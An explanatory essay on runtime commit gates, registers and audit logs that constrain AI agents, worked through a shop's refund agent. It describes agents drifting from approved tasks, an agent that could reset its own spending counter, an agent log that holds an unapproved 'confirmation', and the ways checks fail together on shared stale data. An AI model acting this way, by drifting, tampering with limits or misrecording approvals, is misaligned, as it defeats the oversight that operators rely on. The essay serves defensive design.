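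"Every customer with a valid complaint eventually gets a refund" is not a safety property. However long a customer has waited, the refund could still arrive tomorrow, so the rule is never definitely broken and there is never a step for the monitor to stop. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

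Rules about leaking information fail for a different reason. Whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only one run. Designers can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as "send nothing after reading a confidential file", but this also blocks harmless messages. A gate that blocks everything satisfies every safety property, so the shop should test its constraints on good refunds as well as bad ones.

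A commit gate usually refuses one action and lets the agent continue, while Schneider's monitor halts the whole program. This makes little difference to the theory. Schneider notes that a monitor that can either halt the program or notify it of the refusal can enforce no more policies than one that can only halt it.

A gate can enforce only safety properties, but it can't enforce all of them. "Answer every complaint within 24 hours" is a safety property, because the violation is evident as soon as the 24 hours are over, but the gate can't stop time from passing. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a ban on logins for three time units after a failure, because it can refuse a login, but it can't enforce delivery within three time units of a request,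 because the violation occurs when time passes. The shop could therefore enforce "no refund within 24 hours of a change of card", but for late answers it needs an alarm and someone to respond to it. For the same reason, the driverless vehicle's gate must be able to send a brake command as well as withhold one.

### Memory, decidability and cost

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends this theory to agents whose actions are irreversible and carry data such as names and amounts. The rules differ in how much the gate has to remember:

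| Kind of rule | Memory | Example for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on one action | None | At most 200 euros per refund |
| Ban after an event | One flag | No refunds after staff suspend the agent |
| Match with an earlier action | A flag and a stored identity | Show an order only to the customer who logged in |
| Limit per customer, order or day | A counter or flag for each one | One refund per order; 1,000 euros a day |
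| Fixed overall quota | A fixed set of counters | At most 20,000 euros during a trial period |

For daily limits, a trusted clock attaches the date to each action, and each new date gets its own counter, so nothing has to reset the old one. Some facts, such as whether the customer has paid, come from outside the gate. The theory treats them as yes-or-no answers and assumes they are correct.

Ray proves that a gate of this type can enforce a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognize every violation. Enforcing a rule here means letting no violation through and never blocking or altering a compliant sequence of actions.

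If the rule is a safety property, a gate can enforce it by keeping track of the actions so far and blocking any action that would complete a violation. For the converse, suppose the rule is not a safety property. Then some endless sequence of actions breaks the rule, although every finite beginning of it could still be continued in a way that satisfies the rule. The gate must not block any of those beginnings, so it allows every action in the sequence, and the rule is broken.

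Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A gate that has to allow or refuse each payment immediately can't enforce this rule, but a monitor can if it holds the payment until the confirmation arrives. A commit gate can do much the same by deferring the payment. Both methods work when the confirmation is a manager's approval, which can come before the payment, but not when it is a bank's receipt, which exists only afterwards.

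Before deployment, an engineer may also want to check whether a set of rules can ever block anything, since a rule that never applies is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no program can answer this question for every rule set if the rules may use two counters that can go up or down and be tested for zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so answering the question would mean solving the halting problem, which is undecidable.

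The question is decidable for a more limited rule language in which counters only go up, each test compares one counter with a fixed number, and the rules for one customer don't depend on another customer's data. If the limit is 1,000 euros, for example, all totals above 1,000 are equivalent, so there is a finite number of cases. Because customers are independent, examining one is enough. The memory the analysis requires grows only polynomially with the size of the rules, although it may still take exponential time.

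Both refund limits fit this language. "Refunds may not exceed 5 per cent of today's sales" doesn't fit, because it compares two counters. A rule that subtracts failed refunds from T doesn't fit either. A gate could still enforce these last two rules one action at a time, but the engineer would lose the guarantee that a program can analyse them in advance.

In theory, checking an action takes modest computing resources. Checking time grows polynomially with the size of the rules and of the action, and logarithmically with the number of stored customers, so finding one customer among a million takes about 20 comparisons. Storage grows in proportion to the number of customers. These growth rates come from proofs, and Ray's experiments test other parts of the theory.

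### Rules over sequences

The daily limit is a simple rule over a sequence. With 850 euros already refunded, a refund of 180 passes the single limit but fails the daily one (850 + 180 = 1,030). An hour earlier, when the total was 800, the same proposal would have passed both. A check that uses only the proposal must return the same result each time, so it is wrong once. An agent could also split a refund of 380 euros into two of 190, which would each pass the single limit, but the rule of one refund per order stops the second.

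Some rules are about order rather than amounts. *Sapien* (2026) expresses them as patterns of tool calls, similar to the search patterns in a text editor. It permits a call only if the calls so far, with the new one added, form the beginning of an allowed sequence. The patterns can carry data from one step to the next, so the shop could require the agent to read an order, check the photograph, and then issue a refund, all with the same order number. Without the shared number, an agent could check one customer's photograph and refund another customer.

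### Steps that the agent sets itself

On a long task, an agent also sets its own intermediate goals. If a refund to the original card fails, it might decide to send the money to a bank account the customer mentioned in a message. If the shop allows bank transfers for other tasks, a list of permitted tools would not prevent this.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, check the new goal before the agent can act on it. Someone first approves a structured contract for the whole task. It lists the permitted sequences of actions, the forbidden states, the resources, the outstanding obligations and the condition for finishing. When the agent wants to add, replace or delegate a goal, it submits the change with evidence, and a separate program checks seven conditions:

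1. The evidence refers to this exact change and to the current version of the plan.
2. The new goal belongs to the same approved task, under a goal that is still active.
3. Every sequence of actions it permits is one that the parent goal and the contract still permit.
4. No such sequence reaches a forbidden state, even partway through.
5. It uses no additional resources, and no obligation disappears without proof that the agent has met it.
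6. Completing the new goal and any remaining work also achieves the parent goal.
7. The policy and the relevant facts have not changed since the agent prepared the evidence.

The bank transfer fails the third condition if the contract permits only the original card. Replacing "the order is refunded" with "the customer has stopped complaining" fails the sixth. The agent's written explanation of its goal does not affect the decision. The program can also return that it cannot decide, or that the agent needs a new authorization because something has changed, and both results block the action. Even after approving a goal, the program checks each action again immediately before it takes effect.

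In one example, an agent is diagnosing a failed software release. It may select an unreviewed version, but it must record a review before directing live traffic to that version. The safe and unsafe sequences end with the same action, so only the earlier actions distinguish them.

Zhu and Wang tested 48 pairs of cases, in which the agent stays within the task in one case and drifts outside it in the other. Their program completed all 48 legitimate cases and stopped all 48 drifting cases, refusing 43 and requiring a new authorization in 5. With a plain list of permitted actions, 33 of the 48 drifting cases reached a forbidden state. A stronger comparison method, which checked the full history and the planned continuation, let none reach a forbidden state but allowed 11 that broke the contract in other ways, for example by using more resources or relying on outdated evidence.

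So most of the improvement over the plain list came from considering the history and the plan. The remaining 11 cases are less informative because the stronger comparison wasn't given the data it needed to catch them. Zhu and Wang also constructed the cases themselves, although half take their structure from public benchmarks. The perfect score is good evidence that the program follows its own rules, but it doesn't measure how often real agents drift or how many useful changes of plan the check would refuse.

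Checking a new goal took a median of 84 microseconds on an Apple M4 Max, excluding network and model time. The time increased about 140-fold when the number of possible continuations reached the program's limit of 256. Beyond that limit, the program doesn't decide, and the action is blocked. Writing the contracts probably takes more work, though a shop with hundreds of similar complaints could use one template for most of them.

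### Conditions that nobody wrote down

The main objection to this approach is that harm, intent and context are hard to state formally, and enforcement can't recover a condition that the policy omits, as *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* concedes. The refund for a coat that arrived in perfect order illustrates the problem.

The four refund constraints also allow a refund of 180 euros on an order that cost 30. Once somebody notices this, it is easy to fix by adding a constraint that r may not exceed the price paid. A coverage check would not have found the problem, because the managers' sentence omits the same limit.

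Other conditions are hard to write even when everyone knows about them. The managers want refunds to go to honest customers whose goods arrived damaged, but neither "honest" nor "damaged" is a field in the order database. A program could require a photograph, but deciding whether it shows a torn coat takes judgement.

The usual approach is to put hard limits in code and leave the rest to a model or a person. In *Sapien*, for example, patterns can include conditions in ordinary language, which a separate language model evaluates. In the shop, code would enforce the limits on amounts, a model would examine the photograph, and staff would handle doubtful cases.

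This is a good reply where the code limits the damage that a wrong judgement can do. Even if the model accepts every photograph, the shop loses at most 1,000 euros a day. The reply is weaker where the harm cannot be measured as a number. A single message can reveal a customer's address to a violent former partner, and a daily limit on messages would not prevent that. There the protection depends on the model's judgement, and the accuracy of such models varies widely. In one of Ray's experiments, a gate with a small model reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs but blocked 78 per cent of calls.

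Small losses within the limits can also add up. An agent that wrongly refunds 1,000 euros every day costs the shop 365,000 euros a year without breaking a constraint. The shop needs someone to review the committed refunds as well as the refused ones.

Deferral also has a gap, because a rule has to determine which cases go to a person, and it can miss some. The shop can narrow the gap by describing the ordinary refund precisely and deferring everything else, so that a new currency or an unusual type of order goes to staff even though nobody anticipated it. But a dishonest customer can still send a photograph of somebody else's torn coat, and the gate will commit the refund if the model accepts the photograph and the order is paid, not yet refunded and within both limits.

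## Designing the runtime register

The refund gate looks up facts such as paid(o), refunded(o) and T in the register, so a wrong value there can lead to a wrong decision even when the constraints are correct. The register must give the gate the latest value of each fact, which means overwriting old values, but it must also preserve the values the gate used for each decision so that an auditor can check them later. The simplest solution is to keep two stores, one for the current state, which is updated in place, and one for the record, which is append-only.

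*HALO* (2026), a design for actions that must wait before the system sends them, makes a similar division. It includes a token for sending the action only once in the stored record, and keeps facts that may change in the current state for a final check before sending.

### The state part

Every field in the state part needs an owner (the person or team who answers for its meaning), a list of components allowed to write it, a version, an expiry and a source. For the two running examples, the fields might look like this:

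| Field | Owner | Who may write it | Version | Expiry | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live approvals | Refund manager | The approval service; the gate, but only to mark an approval as used | Changes when staff grant or withdraw an approval, or the gate uses it | After 15 minutes, or at first use | A signed-in member of staff |
| Limits used (T) | Finance team | The gate | Goes up by one at every change | End of the day | The gate's own payments and reservations |
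| Resource versions | Order team | The order database | The order's revision number | At the order's next change | The order database |
| Sensor readings | Vehicle safety team | The sensor's driver software | The reading's sequence number | A fraction of a second after measurement | The distance sensor |
| Mode (normal or suspended) | Operations manager | Duty staff; the gate, but only to suspend | Goes up by one at every change | None | A signed command |

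The agent doesn't appear in the "who may write it" column. If it could write T, it could reset the day's total to zero and keep paying.

Versions show whether a fact has changed since the gate read it, which matters when two updates race. Expiry times guard against facts that should have changed but haven't. If a sensor stops working, its last reading stays in the register, and without an expiry time the gate would keep treating 40 metres of clear road as current while the vehicle moved. Each reading also needs the time it was measured, not the time it arrived, because at 15 metres per second a reading that arrives half a second late is already off by 7.5 metres.

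The gate may set the mode field to suspend refunds by itself, for example when the order database stops responding, but only a person can resume them. Otherwise a fault in the gate could resume refunds that staff had suspended for good reasons.

### The record part

The gate adds an entry to the record part for every proposal, including those it refuses.

| Field | Owner | Who may write it | Version | Source |
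|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent's developers | The gate, which copies it exactly | A hash of the content | The agent |
| Constraints evaluated | Finance team | The gate | The version of the rules | The rule files |
| Evidence used | The owner of each fact | The gate | The version of each value | The state part |
| Verdict | The gate's engineers | The gate | None, because it never changes | The gate's evaluation |
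| Outcome | Payments team | The component that contacts the payment service | A new line for each new report | The payment service's reply |

The whole entry stays until the end of a retention period, so these fields don't expire the way a sensor reading does. If an entry turns out to be wrong, the shop adds a correction that refers to it and leaves the original unchanged.

In a small organization, one program may do all of this writing. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, propose a stricter arrangement in which separate authorities handle planning, enforcement, effects and recordkeeping. They argue that the record's completeness then depends on whether the component that produces effects is the only one with the credentials to do so. If the agent also has a key to the payment service, no register design can make the record complete.

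### One refused refund

Suppose the shop has refunded 850 euros today and the agent proposes another 180. The complete entry could be:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 4,812 |
| Received | 6 October 2026, 14:07:31.204 |
| Proposal | Refund 180 euros for order 7731 to the original card |
| Proposed by | Refund agent, version 2.3 |
| Hash of the proposal | 5e1c…09 |
| Rules | Refund rules, version 14 |
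| 0 < r ≤ 200 | True (r = 180) |
| paid(o) is true | True (order database, order version 12, read at 14:07:31.207) |
| refunded(o) is false | True (record of refunds, version 12, read at 14:07:31.207) |
| T + r ≤ 1,000 | False (850 + 180 = 1,030; T at version 37, read at 14:07:31.208) |
| Approvals presented | None |
| Mode | Normal, version 3 |
| Verdict | Block |
| Status | Refused |
| Outcome | No request sent; T remains 850 |
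| Previous entry's hash | 91bd…4e |
| This entry's hash and signature | c07a…f2, signed with the gate's key |

Anyone with this entry and version 14 of the rules can repeat the calculation. An entry that contained only "over the daily limit" would be much less useful, because T will have changed by tomorrow and nobody could check the sum. The three constraints that passed belong in the entry too. If the shop later finds that order 7731 was never paid for, the entry shows which version of the order the gate relied on.

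The amount and the card are easy to leave out. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that an IETF working-group draft on agent authorization has seven minimum audit fields, which include the requested action but omit details such as its recipient. For a refund, such a log would show that the agent asked to make a payment, but not how much or to whom.

### Recording before acting

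A refusal needs only one entry, because nothing happens afterwards. A refund that the gate allows involves two systems, the register and the payment service, and either can fail while the other continues. The order in which the shop writes to them determines what it can reconstruct after a failure.

Suppose T is 820 and the gate sends a 150-euro refund before recording it. If the gate crashes just after the payment, the true total is 970 but the register still shows 820. The next proposal, for 180 euros, passes (820 + 180 = 1,000), and the shop has now paid 1,150. If the gate instead records the refund as paid before sending it, a crash between the two steps leaves the register showing a payment the customer never received.

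The usual answer is to record the intention, act, and then record the result:

1. The gate reads the state part and evaluates the constraints.
2. If they all hold, it makes three changes in one database transaction. It writes an entry with the status *prepared*, adds the amount to T as a reservation, and marks any approval as used.
3. It sends the request to the payment service.
4. When the reply arrives, it adds the result to the record.

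Databases use a similar method called write-ahead logging. *LogAct* (2026) explains that a database writes a description of each transaction to a log before it changes the stored data. After a crash, it can use the log to redo or undo the change. An agent's log is less useful for recovery because an agent's actions follow no fixed format with a built-in undo, and they take effect in an outside world that nobody can save and restore. The prepared entry shows what the gate was about to do, but it can't be used to recover money already sent.

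*ZeroGate* (2026) combines the changes of step 2 in one transaction, which uses up the permission and stores its receipt. This transaction must finish before the action goes to the component that sends it. The accompanying proof covers the decision to admit the action and explicitly excludes the result of the external call. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, also stores each record before anything that record authorizes leaves the process. A single component does all the writing, so entries have one definite order.

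*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the programs that run agents, distinguishes two ways to store a record. Handing it to the operating system protects it if the program crashes. Forcing it onto the storage device also protects it in a power cut, but takes longer. The study tested only the faster method. The shop should probably accept the delay for prepared entries, since each one is the only record of a payment that may be under way.

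### What a crash leaves behind

An entry can have four statuses:

- *Prepared* means that the gate has allowed the action and reserved the amount, but has no result yet.
- *Committed* means that the payment service has confirmed the refund.
- *Refused* means that the gate or the payment service rejected it, so no money moved.
- *Unknown* means that the gate has lost track of a prepared entry, usually because of a crash or a missing reply.

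A proposal that the gate defers has none of these yet, and gets one after the later decision.

| Moment of the crash | Left in the record | Has the money gone? | After the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gate finishes writing the entry | Nothing, or an incomplete last line | No | Skip the incomplete line; the agent may propose again |
| After the prepared entry, before the request leaves | Prepared | No | Change to unknown and ask the payment service |
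| After the payment, before the gate records the result | Prepared | Yes | Change to unknown and ask the payment service |
| After the gate records the result | Committed or refused | Only if committed | Nothing to do |

The register looks the same whether the crash came just before the request was sent or just after the payment was made. No improvement to the register can remove this ambiguity, because the record of the payment is on another company's computer. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) therefore models events in the outside world separately from the agent system's observations of them. Software confuses the two if it takes a missing reply to mean that no payment was made.

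*Nexus* (2026) reports an experiment on this gap. The test stopped an agent after an outside service had stored the third of six effects but before the agent received the confirmation. It covered four recovery methods, with six runs each. All 24 runs eventually produced the correct output, but the outside service recorded 174 effects instead of the 144 needed. A check of the final output would have missed the 30 repeats, each of which would have been a second payment if the effects had been refunds.

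One of the four methods paused when a result was missing, and no further effect occurred until someone requested a retry. The pause prevented automatic repeats, but the person still had to retry without confirmation that the first attempt had failed.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* uses the label "outcome unknown, check before repeating" for such calls. In the tested program, a call that never started can get the same label after a crash, which is inconvenient but cautious. The study also warns that a tool's process can keep running after the agent program crashes, so an action marked unknown may still complete later. The shop shouldn't rely on a single query immediately after the restart, because the payment may not have gone through yet.

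A refund whose outcome is unknown keeps its reservation, so T stays at 970 until someone finds out whether the refund was paid. Its approval also stays used. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) likewise bars a failed or uncertain effect from reusing its one-time permission. If the payment service confirms that it paid nothing, the gate can release the 150 euros. But this means subtracting from T, which takes the daily limit outside the class of rules that Ray's method can analyse in advance. A cautious shop could leave failed refunds in the total until midnight.

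### What a chain of hashes proves

A record that someone can quietly edit is weak evidence after an incident. Most designs address this with hashes. A hash function turns any text into a short value, and changing a single character gives a different value. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization system for agents, each row of the log contains its own hash and that of the row before. If hₙ is the hash of row n and cₙ its content, then

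hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, n, cₙ),

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Suppose someone changes 180 to 18 in entry 4,812. The stored hash no longer matches the content. If they recalculate it, it no longer matches the copy in entry 4,813, and so on to the end of the log. The system can recompute the whole chain and report whether the first break is a missing number, a wrong link or a changed row.

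However, a person with full control of the database can recalculate every hash to produce a consistent false history. Deleting the newest entries also leaves a valid, shorter chain. *aiAuthZ* concedes that only a copy of the latest hash, stored where that person can't change it, would expose a complete rewrite. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also notes that when operators keep logs on their own systems, outsiders still have to trust them, and it proposes putting the hashes on a blockchain outside the agent system's control. For the shop, emailing the latest hash to its accountant every evening would probably be enough.

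Signatures add evidence of who wrote an entry. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* requires a signature on each record to protect its content and a chain across records to reveal any that were removed or reordered. The log in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), an experiment on failures in agents' tool calls, uses one secret key both to create and to check its authentication codes, so it offers no protection against whoever controls that key. Public-key signatures let an auditor check entries without being able to forge them.

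These measures show that nobody has altered an entry since a certain time, but not that the entry was true. If the order database wrongly listed order 7731 as paid, the gate would copy the error into its record, then sign and protect it like any correct entry. A chain also doesn't show that the record is complete, because an action that nobody logged leaves no gap in the numbering.

Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email. Its policy requires each email with an attachment to have prior permission from an authorization server. For one such email, the agent's log contains a confirmation, under the user's name, from the agent's own chat window. The mail gateway recorded the delivery, but the authorization server has no matching permission. If the server's log is complete, the firm's claim is false, and no hash in the agent's log would have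 revealed this. For another email, the agent's log lacks an identifier and the server's log for that hour is lost, so nobody can determine whether the email complied with the policy.

Zhao concludes that a claim about an agent should name the records that would settle it and who writes each one. At least one record must come from outside the agent. For the shop's refunds, that record is the payment company's statement, which neither the agent nor the gate can write.

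### A receipt for one exact action

The approvals in the state part need more structure than a yes or no, because an approval for one refund must not work for another. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Is Not Authority*, give a detailed structure for financial agents. Their system, SAGE-Fin, controls three kinds of effect, namely messages to customers, trades, and changes to risk policy. Each needs a receipt, which is a permission with eleven parts:

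R = (κ, i, u, h_c, h_x, s, a, h_Π, t_i, t_e, χ)

| Part | Meaning | For a 150-euro refund |
|---|---|---|
| κ | Type of receipt | Permission to pay |
| i | Issuer | The shop's approval service |
| u | Account or other subject | The customer's account |
| h_c | Hash of the structured request | Refund, order 7731, 150 euros |
| h_x | Hash of the exact message to be sent | The payment request itself |
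| s | Scope | Refunds to the original card |
| a | Highest authority granted | 150 euros |
| h_Π | Hash of the policy | Refund rules, version 14 |
| t_i, t_e | Times of issue and expiry | 14:00 and 14:15 |
| χ | Conditions that must hold at the time of use | Order not yet refunded; T + r ≤ 1,000 |

When the agent uses a receipt, the gate rebuilds the structured request from current information and checks every part. The message must stay within the authority requested, and the request must be within both the receipt's limit and the current limit. All required evidence must be present and up to date, and the message must not have a forbidden effect.

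The type matters because a system collects many receipts that record progress without permitting anything. In one test case, SAGE-Fin's prototype made a valid budget reservation for a purchase of Apple shares but later refused the purchase, partly because the evidence was stale.

Tang and colleagues prove five theorems:

1. Every controlled effect has an earlier receipt, from a trusted issuer, that matches it and is still valid when the effect occurs. Further proposals, checks or approvals produce no effect by themselves.
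2. A progress receipt, or a receipt for a different kind of effect, can't take the place of the right one.
3. Every trade instruction that the gate accepts has a trading receipt and stays within both the issued limit and the current one.
4. Every risk policy that the gate enforces is exactly the one in its deployment receipt.
5. A trading receipt with limits on market conditions stops working if the market becomes too stressed, illiquid or uncertain, if the estimate of those conditions is out of date, or if the receipt expires.

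The first theorem's proof goes through a history one event at a time. An event that isn't the use of a receipt adds no effect. If an event is an effect, by assumption the gate accepted it, and the definition of acceptance includes every condition in the theorem. The other theorems have similar proofs.

So the theorems depend mostly on their assumptions. Every effect must go through the gate, and these components must be trustworthy: the compiler that builds the structured request, the registries of approved evidence and checks, the providers of evidence, the clocks, the data feeds, the links between hashes and content, and the issuer of receipts. Much of the runtime register is on this list. If T is wrong, the shop can exceed its daily limit without contradicting any of the theorems. The theorems also don't guarantee that any action goes ahead.

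The prototype also doesn't record which receipts have been used, so the same receipt could authorize the same message twice, which matters for refunds. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that preventing it requires an atomically updated ledger of spent receipts. The shop's register prevents reuse by marking the approval as used in the same transaction that writes the prepared entry.

The tests show that the software follows its specification. The prototype and a separate reference program agreed on all 616 cases, but the same team wrote the rules, the cases and the expected answers. A simplified version that checked receipts only when issuing them approved 61 of the 587 cases that the full version refuses. This illustrates the value of a later check but doesn't measure how often it matters in practice. SAGE-Fin's gate for messages has also handled real customer requests at a cryptocurrency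 platform, where a separate operations team reviewed it favourably. The platform did not allow any figures from that review to be published.

### Shared counters and a failing register

Every refund must update T, and these updates must happen one at a time. If an update takes 5 milliseconds, the register can handle at most 200 a second, far more than the shop needs. But if the gate locks T until the payment service replies, and the reply takes two seconds, the maximum falls to one refund every two seconds. The reservation avoids this because the gate can unlock T as soon as it has written the prepared entry.

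A much larger business could divide the limit among several counters. Four counters of 250 euros each would let four gates work independently without exceeding 1,000 in total. The drawback is that a gate may block a refund that the overall limit would allow. If each counter has 100 euros left, 400 euros remain in total, but no single counter can cover a refund of 150.

When the register is unavailable, the gate can't evaluate the constraints, and for payments it should refuse or defer. *ZeroGate* accepts that a gate may then refuse actions that the current policy would have allowed. A backup copy of the register reduces these interruptions, but it has to be up to date, because a copy that is missing the latest refund has the wrong T.

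A register that responds with wrong values is more dangerous, because nothing appears to be broken. *ZeroGate* describes a case where a remote authority withdraws a permission but the gate still has the old version. Every local check passes because the permission matches the local database. For T, the regular comparison with the payment company's statement would reveal the error, which the shop can correct with a new entry. An error in either direction is worth investigating, since a total that is too high makes the gate refuse customers with good claims.

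### Storage, privacy and the EU's logging duty

At 2 kilobytes an entry and 1,000 proposals a day, a shop's record grows by only about 0.7 gigabytes a year. A vehicle that issues 50 commands a second would produce 360 megabytes an hour at the same entry size, so its engineers might keep full entries only for refusals and mode changes, and save a few numbers for each accepted command.

Privacy is harder, because the record contains names, purchases and complaints, and deleting a row breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* solves this by encrypting the personal content and computing the chain's hash from only the decision and a separate hash of the content. The system can later erase the encrypted content and log the erasure without breaking the chain, and the log still shows when the gate refused entry 4,812. A hash alone may not conceal short data such as a phone number, because anyone with the hash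 can try every possible number until one matches. The shop should therefore combine such data with a secret random value before hashing it.

The law sets a minimum for some systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Guides from before July 2026 may give the old deadline of 2 August 2026.

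The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use. *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a minimum set of fields only for remote biometric identification, including the time of each use and the people who verified the result. Article 19, on the same site, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. IAPP reports the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

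A refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but one that also decided on customers' credit might be. Even for that agent, an ordinary database table could satisfy Article 12, which doesn't require cryptographic protection (*Agent Flight Recorder*, 2026). Article 12 also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, so a shop that wants to prove its refunds stayed within 1,000 euros a day has to decide which records it needs.

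## Choosing the evidence behind each check

If the register wrongly lists order 7731 as not yet refunded, the gate will allow a second refund. Adding another check, perhaps by a different language model, won't prevent this if it relies on the same outdated data. Suppose the shop copies its order database to a cache every ten minutes, and the agent, the gate and the extra model all read the cache. If a member of staff refunds the order by hand at 14:03, no check that reads the cache will find the refund until the next copy.

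The two readings have the same evidence lineage, which is the chain of upstream sources that evidence comes from. The payment company's statement has a different lineage, so it can show the refund even when the cache is out of date.

### Why several checks fail together

The International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safety guide, *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992), defines a common-cause failure as multiple components failing from shared root causes. Analysts usually assume that components of different designs won't fail together, but the guide warns about different components that contain identical parts. The same warning applies to two different language models that read the same cache.

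Physical sensors can also fail together. In November 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed off the French coast on a test flight, killing all seven people on board. Investigators blamed crew errors and incorrect maintenance, which had let water into the sensors that measure the wing's angle to the airflow. The water froze in flight and disabled more than one sensor at once.

Agreement between two checks looks the same whether or not they share a source. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, works through a simple case. Two reports both say that something is true, each is right 70 per cent of the time, and the odds beforehand were even. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability that they are right is still 0.70. If they are independent, it is

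0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.845.

A program that has only the two reports can't give the right answer in both cases. It also needs the source of each report.

Reading one source several times helps a little. In Bara's model, the source has an error with variance σ², and each reading adds its own error with variance ν². The average of m readings has an error variance of σ² + ν²/m. Extra readings shrink only the second term, so they don't reduce errors in the source itself, such as those from a stale cache.

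Bara tested this with a small language model that estimated revenue from invented company memos. A method that treated reports as independent became far too confident as more of them came from a single memo. Its 95 per cent ranges contained the true value 94 per cent of the time with one report and 26 per cent with 32. With 16 reports on 16 separate memos, it did as well as a method that took lineage into account. Comparing the reports' wording was a poor substitute for lineage, because a program that grouped similar reports was very sensitive to how they were written and hardly at all to how many sources they had. Maxwell (2026), in *Epistemic Guard*, describes an everyday version of the problem on the web, where copies of one page on several sites can pass for several sources.

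Using different models doesn't make their errors independent either. If n checks have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry roughly as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent checks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4. These three were also much more accurate than the small models in the same study, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that accurate models share more of their errors. All these models were judging text or answering questions, so the exact figures may not apply to a gate.

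A chain of checks that must all approve has the same limit. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) calculates the effect when half the proposals are wrong and each check catches 70 per cent of errors. If the checks are independent, only 0.24 per cent of the proposals that pass five of them are wrong. With a correlation of 0.3, the figure is 4.7 per cent, about 20 times as high. Errors that get past the early checks are the kind such checks tend to miss, so later checks catch fewer of them. Han suggests changing the model family, the type of input or the source of evidence.

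### Changing the model or changing the source

In a study published in September 2026, Zheng and colleagues measured which of these changes helps a commit gate more. They wrote 48 task templates, twelve each for job schedulers, data pipelines, storage systems and access management. Each template specifies an operation, the conditions that must hold and the effect. They combined ten versions of each template with six fault regimes to produce 2,880 scenarios.

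Each scenario has three views of the data. A is what the agent originally read. A′ is a second interface to the same upstream source. B is a separately maintained copy, which independently lags behind 10 per cent of the time. In one task, the agent tries to change a database's structure, which requires a current approval. If someone has revoked the approval and the upstream source is stale, A and A′ both show the old approval, and only an up-to-date B shows the revocation.

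Two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-8B, acted as agents and produced 5,760 proposals. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, checked them. Zheng and colleagues saved every proposal and verdict and replayed them under each policy, so no policy got easier proposals than another. They used 24 templates to develop the policies, 8 to calibrate them and the remaining 16 to test them.

For the main comparison, two checks had to approve each proposal. One was always Qwen3-4B reading A′. The other was either the same model or Phi-4-mini, reading either A′ or B. The table gives the percentage of unsafe proposals that both checks approved:

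| Fault | Same model, same source | Different model, same source | Same model, different source | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A is stale | 16.3 | 12.2 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| A and A′ are stale | 91.5 | 81.7 | 9.8 | 7.3 |
| An update is only partly complete | 82.7 | 61.5 | 13.4 | 9.5 |
| An earlier commit has an unclear result | 95.0 | 86.2 | 61.3 | 55.0 |
| Every source is stale | 87.4 | 75.3 | 80.5 | 41.4 |
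| All 849 unsafe proposals | 74.2 | 62.9 | 33.3 | 22.9 |

The sixth regime has no fault and produced no unsafe proposals. Across the other regimes, changing the source reduced false approvals by 40.9 percentage points (95 per cent interval 33.1 to 47.9), and changing the model reduced them by 11.3 points (3.8 to 21.5). B helped most when A and A′ were stale, but for the single model this benefit nearly disappeared when B was stale too.

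Even the 11-point gain from adding a second model may overstate the value of a second opinion, because most of it probably comes from replacing a lenient checker with a strict one. Phi-4-mini alone, reading A′, approved 63.6 per cent of unsafe proposals, almost the same share as the two models voting together. It also rejected 31.4 per cent of safe proposals, compared with 12.1 per cent for Qwen3-4B.

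Zheng and colleagues also ran the comparison with simple rule-based checkers designed to make independent errors. Two different checkers approved 65.9 per cent of unsafe proposals when they shared a source, and 22.8 per cent when one of them read B instead. So stale data can make checks fail together even if the checkers have nothing else in common.

### Selecting a plan for each case

Reading an independent source for every action can use a lot of resources and is unnecessary when the original reading is fresh. Zheng and colleagues therefore built a controller that chooses among 37 verification plans. The plans combine five mechanisms: the same model checking A′, the other model checking A′, a reading of B, a guard inside the database transaction, and deferral to a person. One plan might run the guard first and then read B.

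The controller sorts each proposal into a context, using only information that a real gate would have, such as the age of A, the result of the last tool call, whether A′ and B appear healthy, and whether a guard is available. For each context it uses the plan p with the lowest score in the training data:

score(p) = c(p) − 4q(p) + ν r(p)

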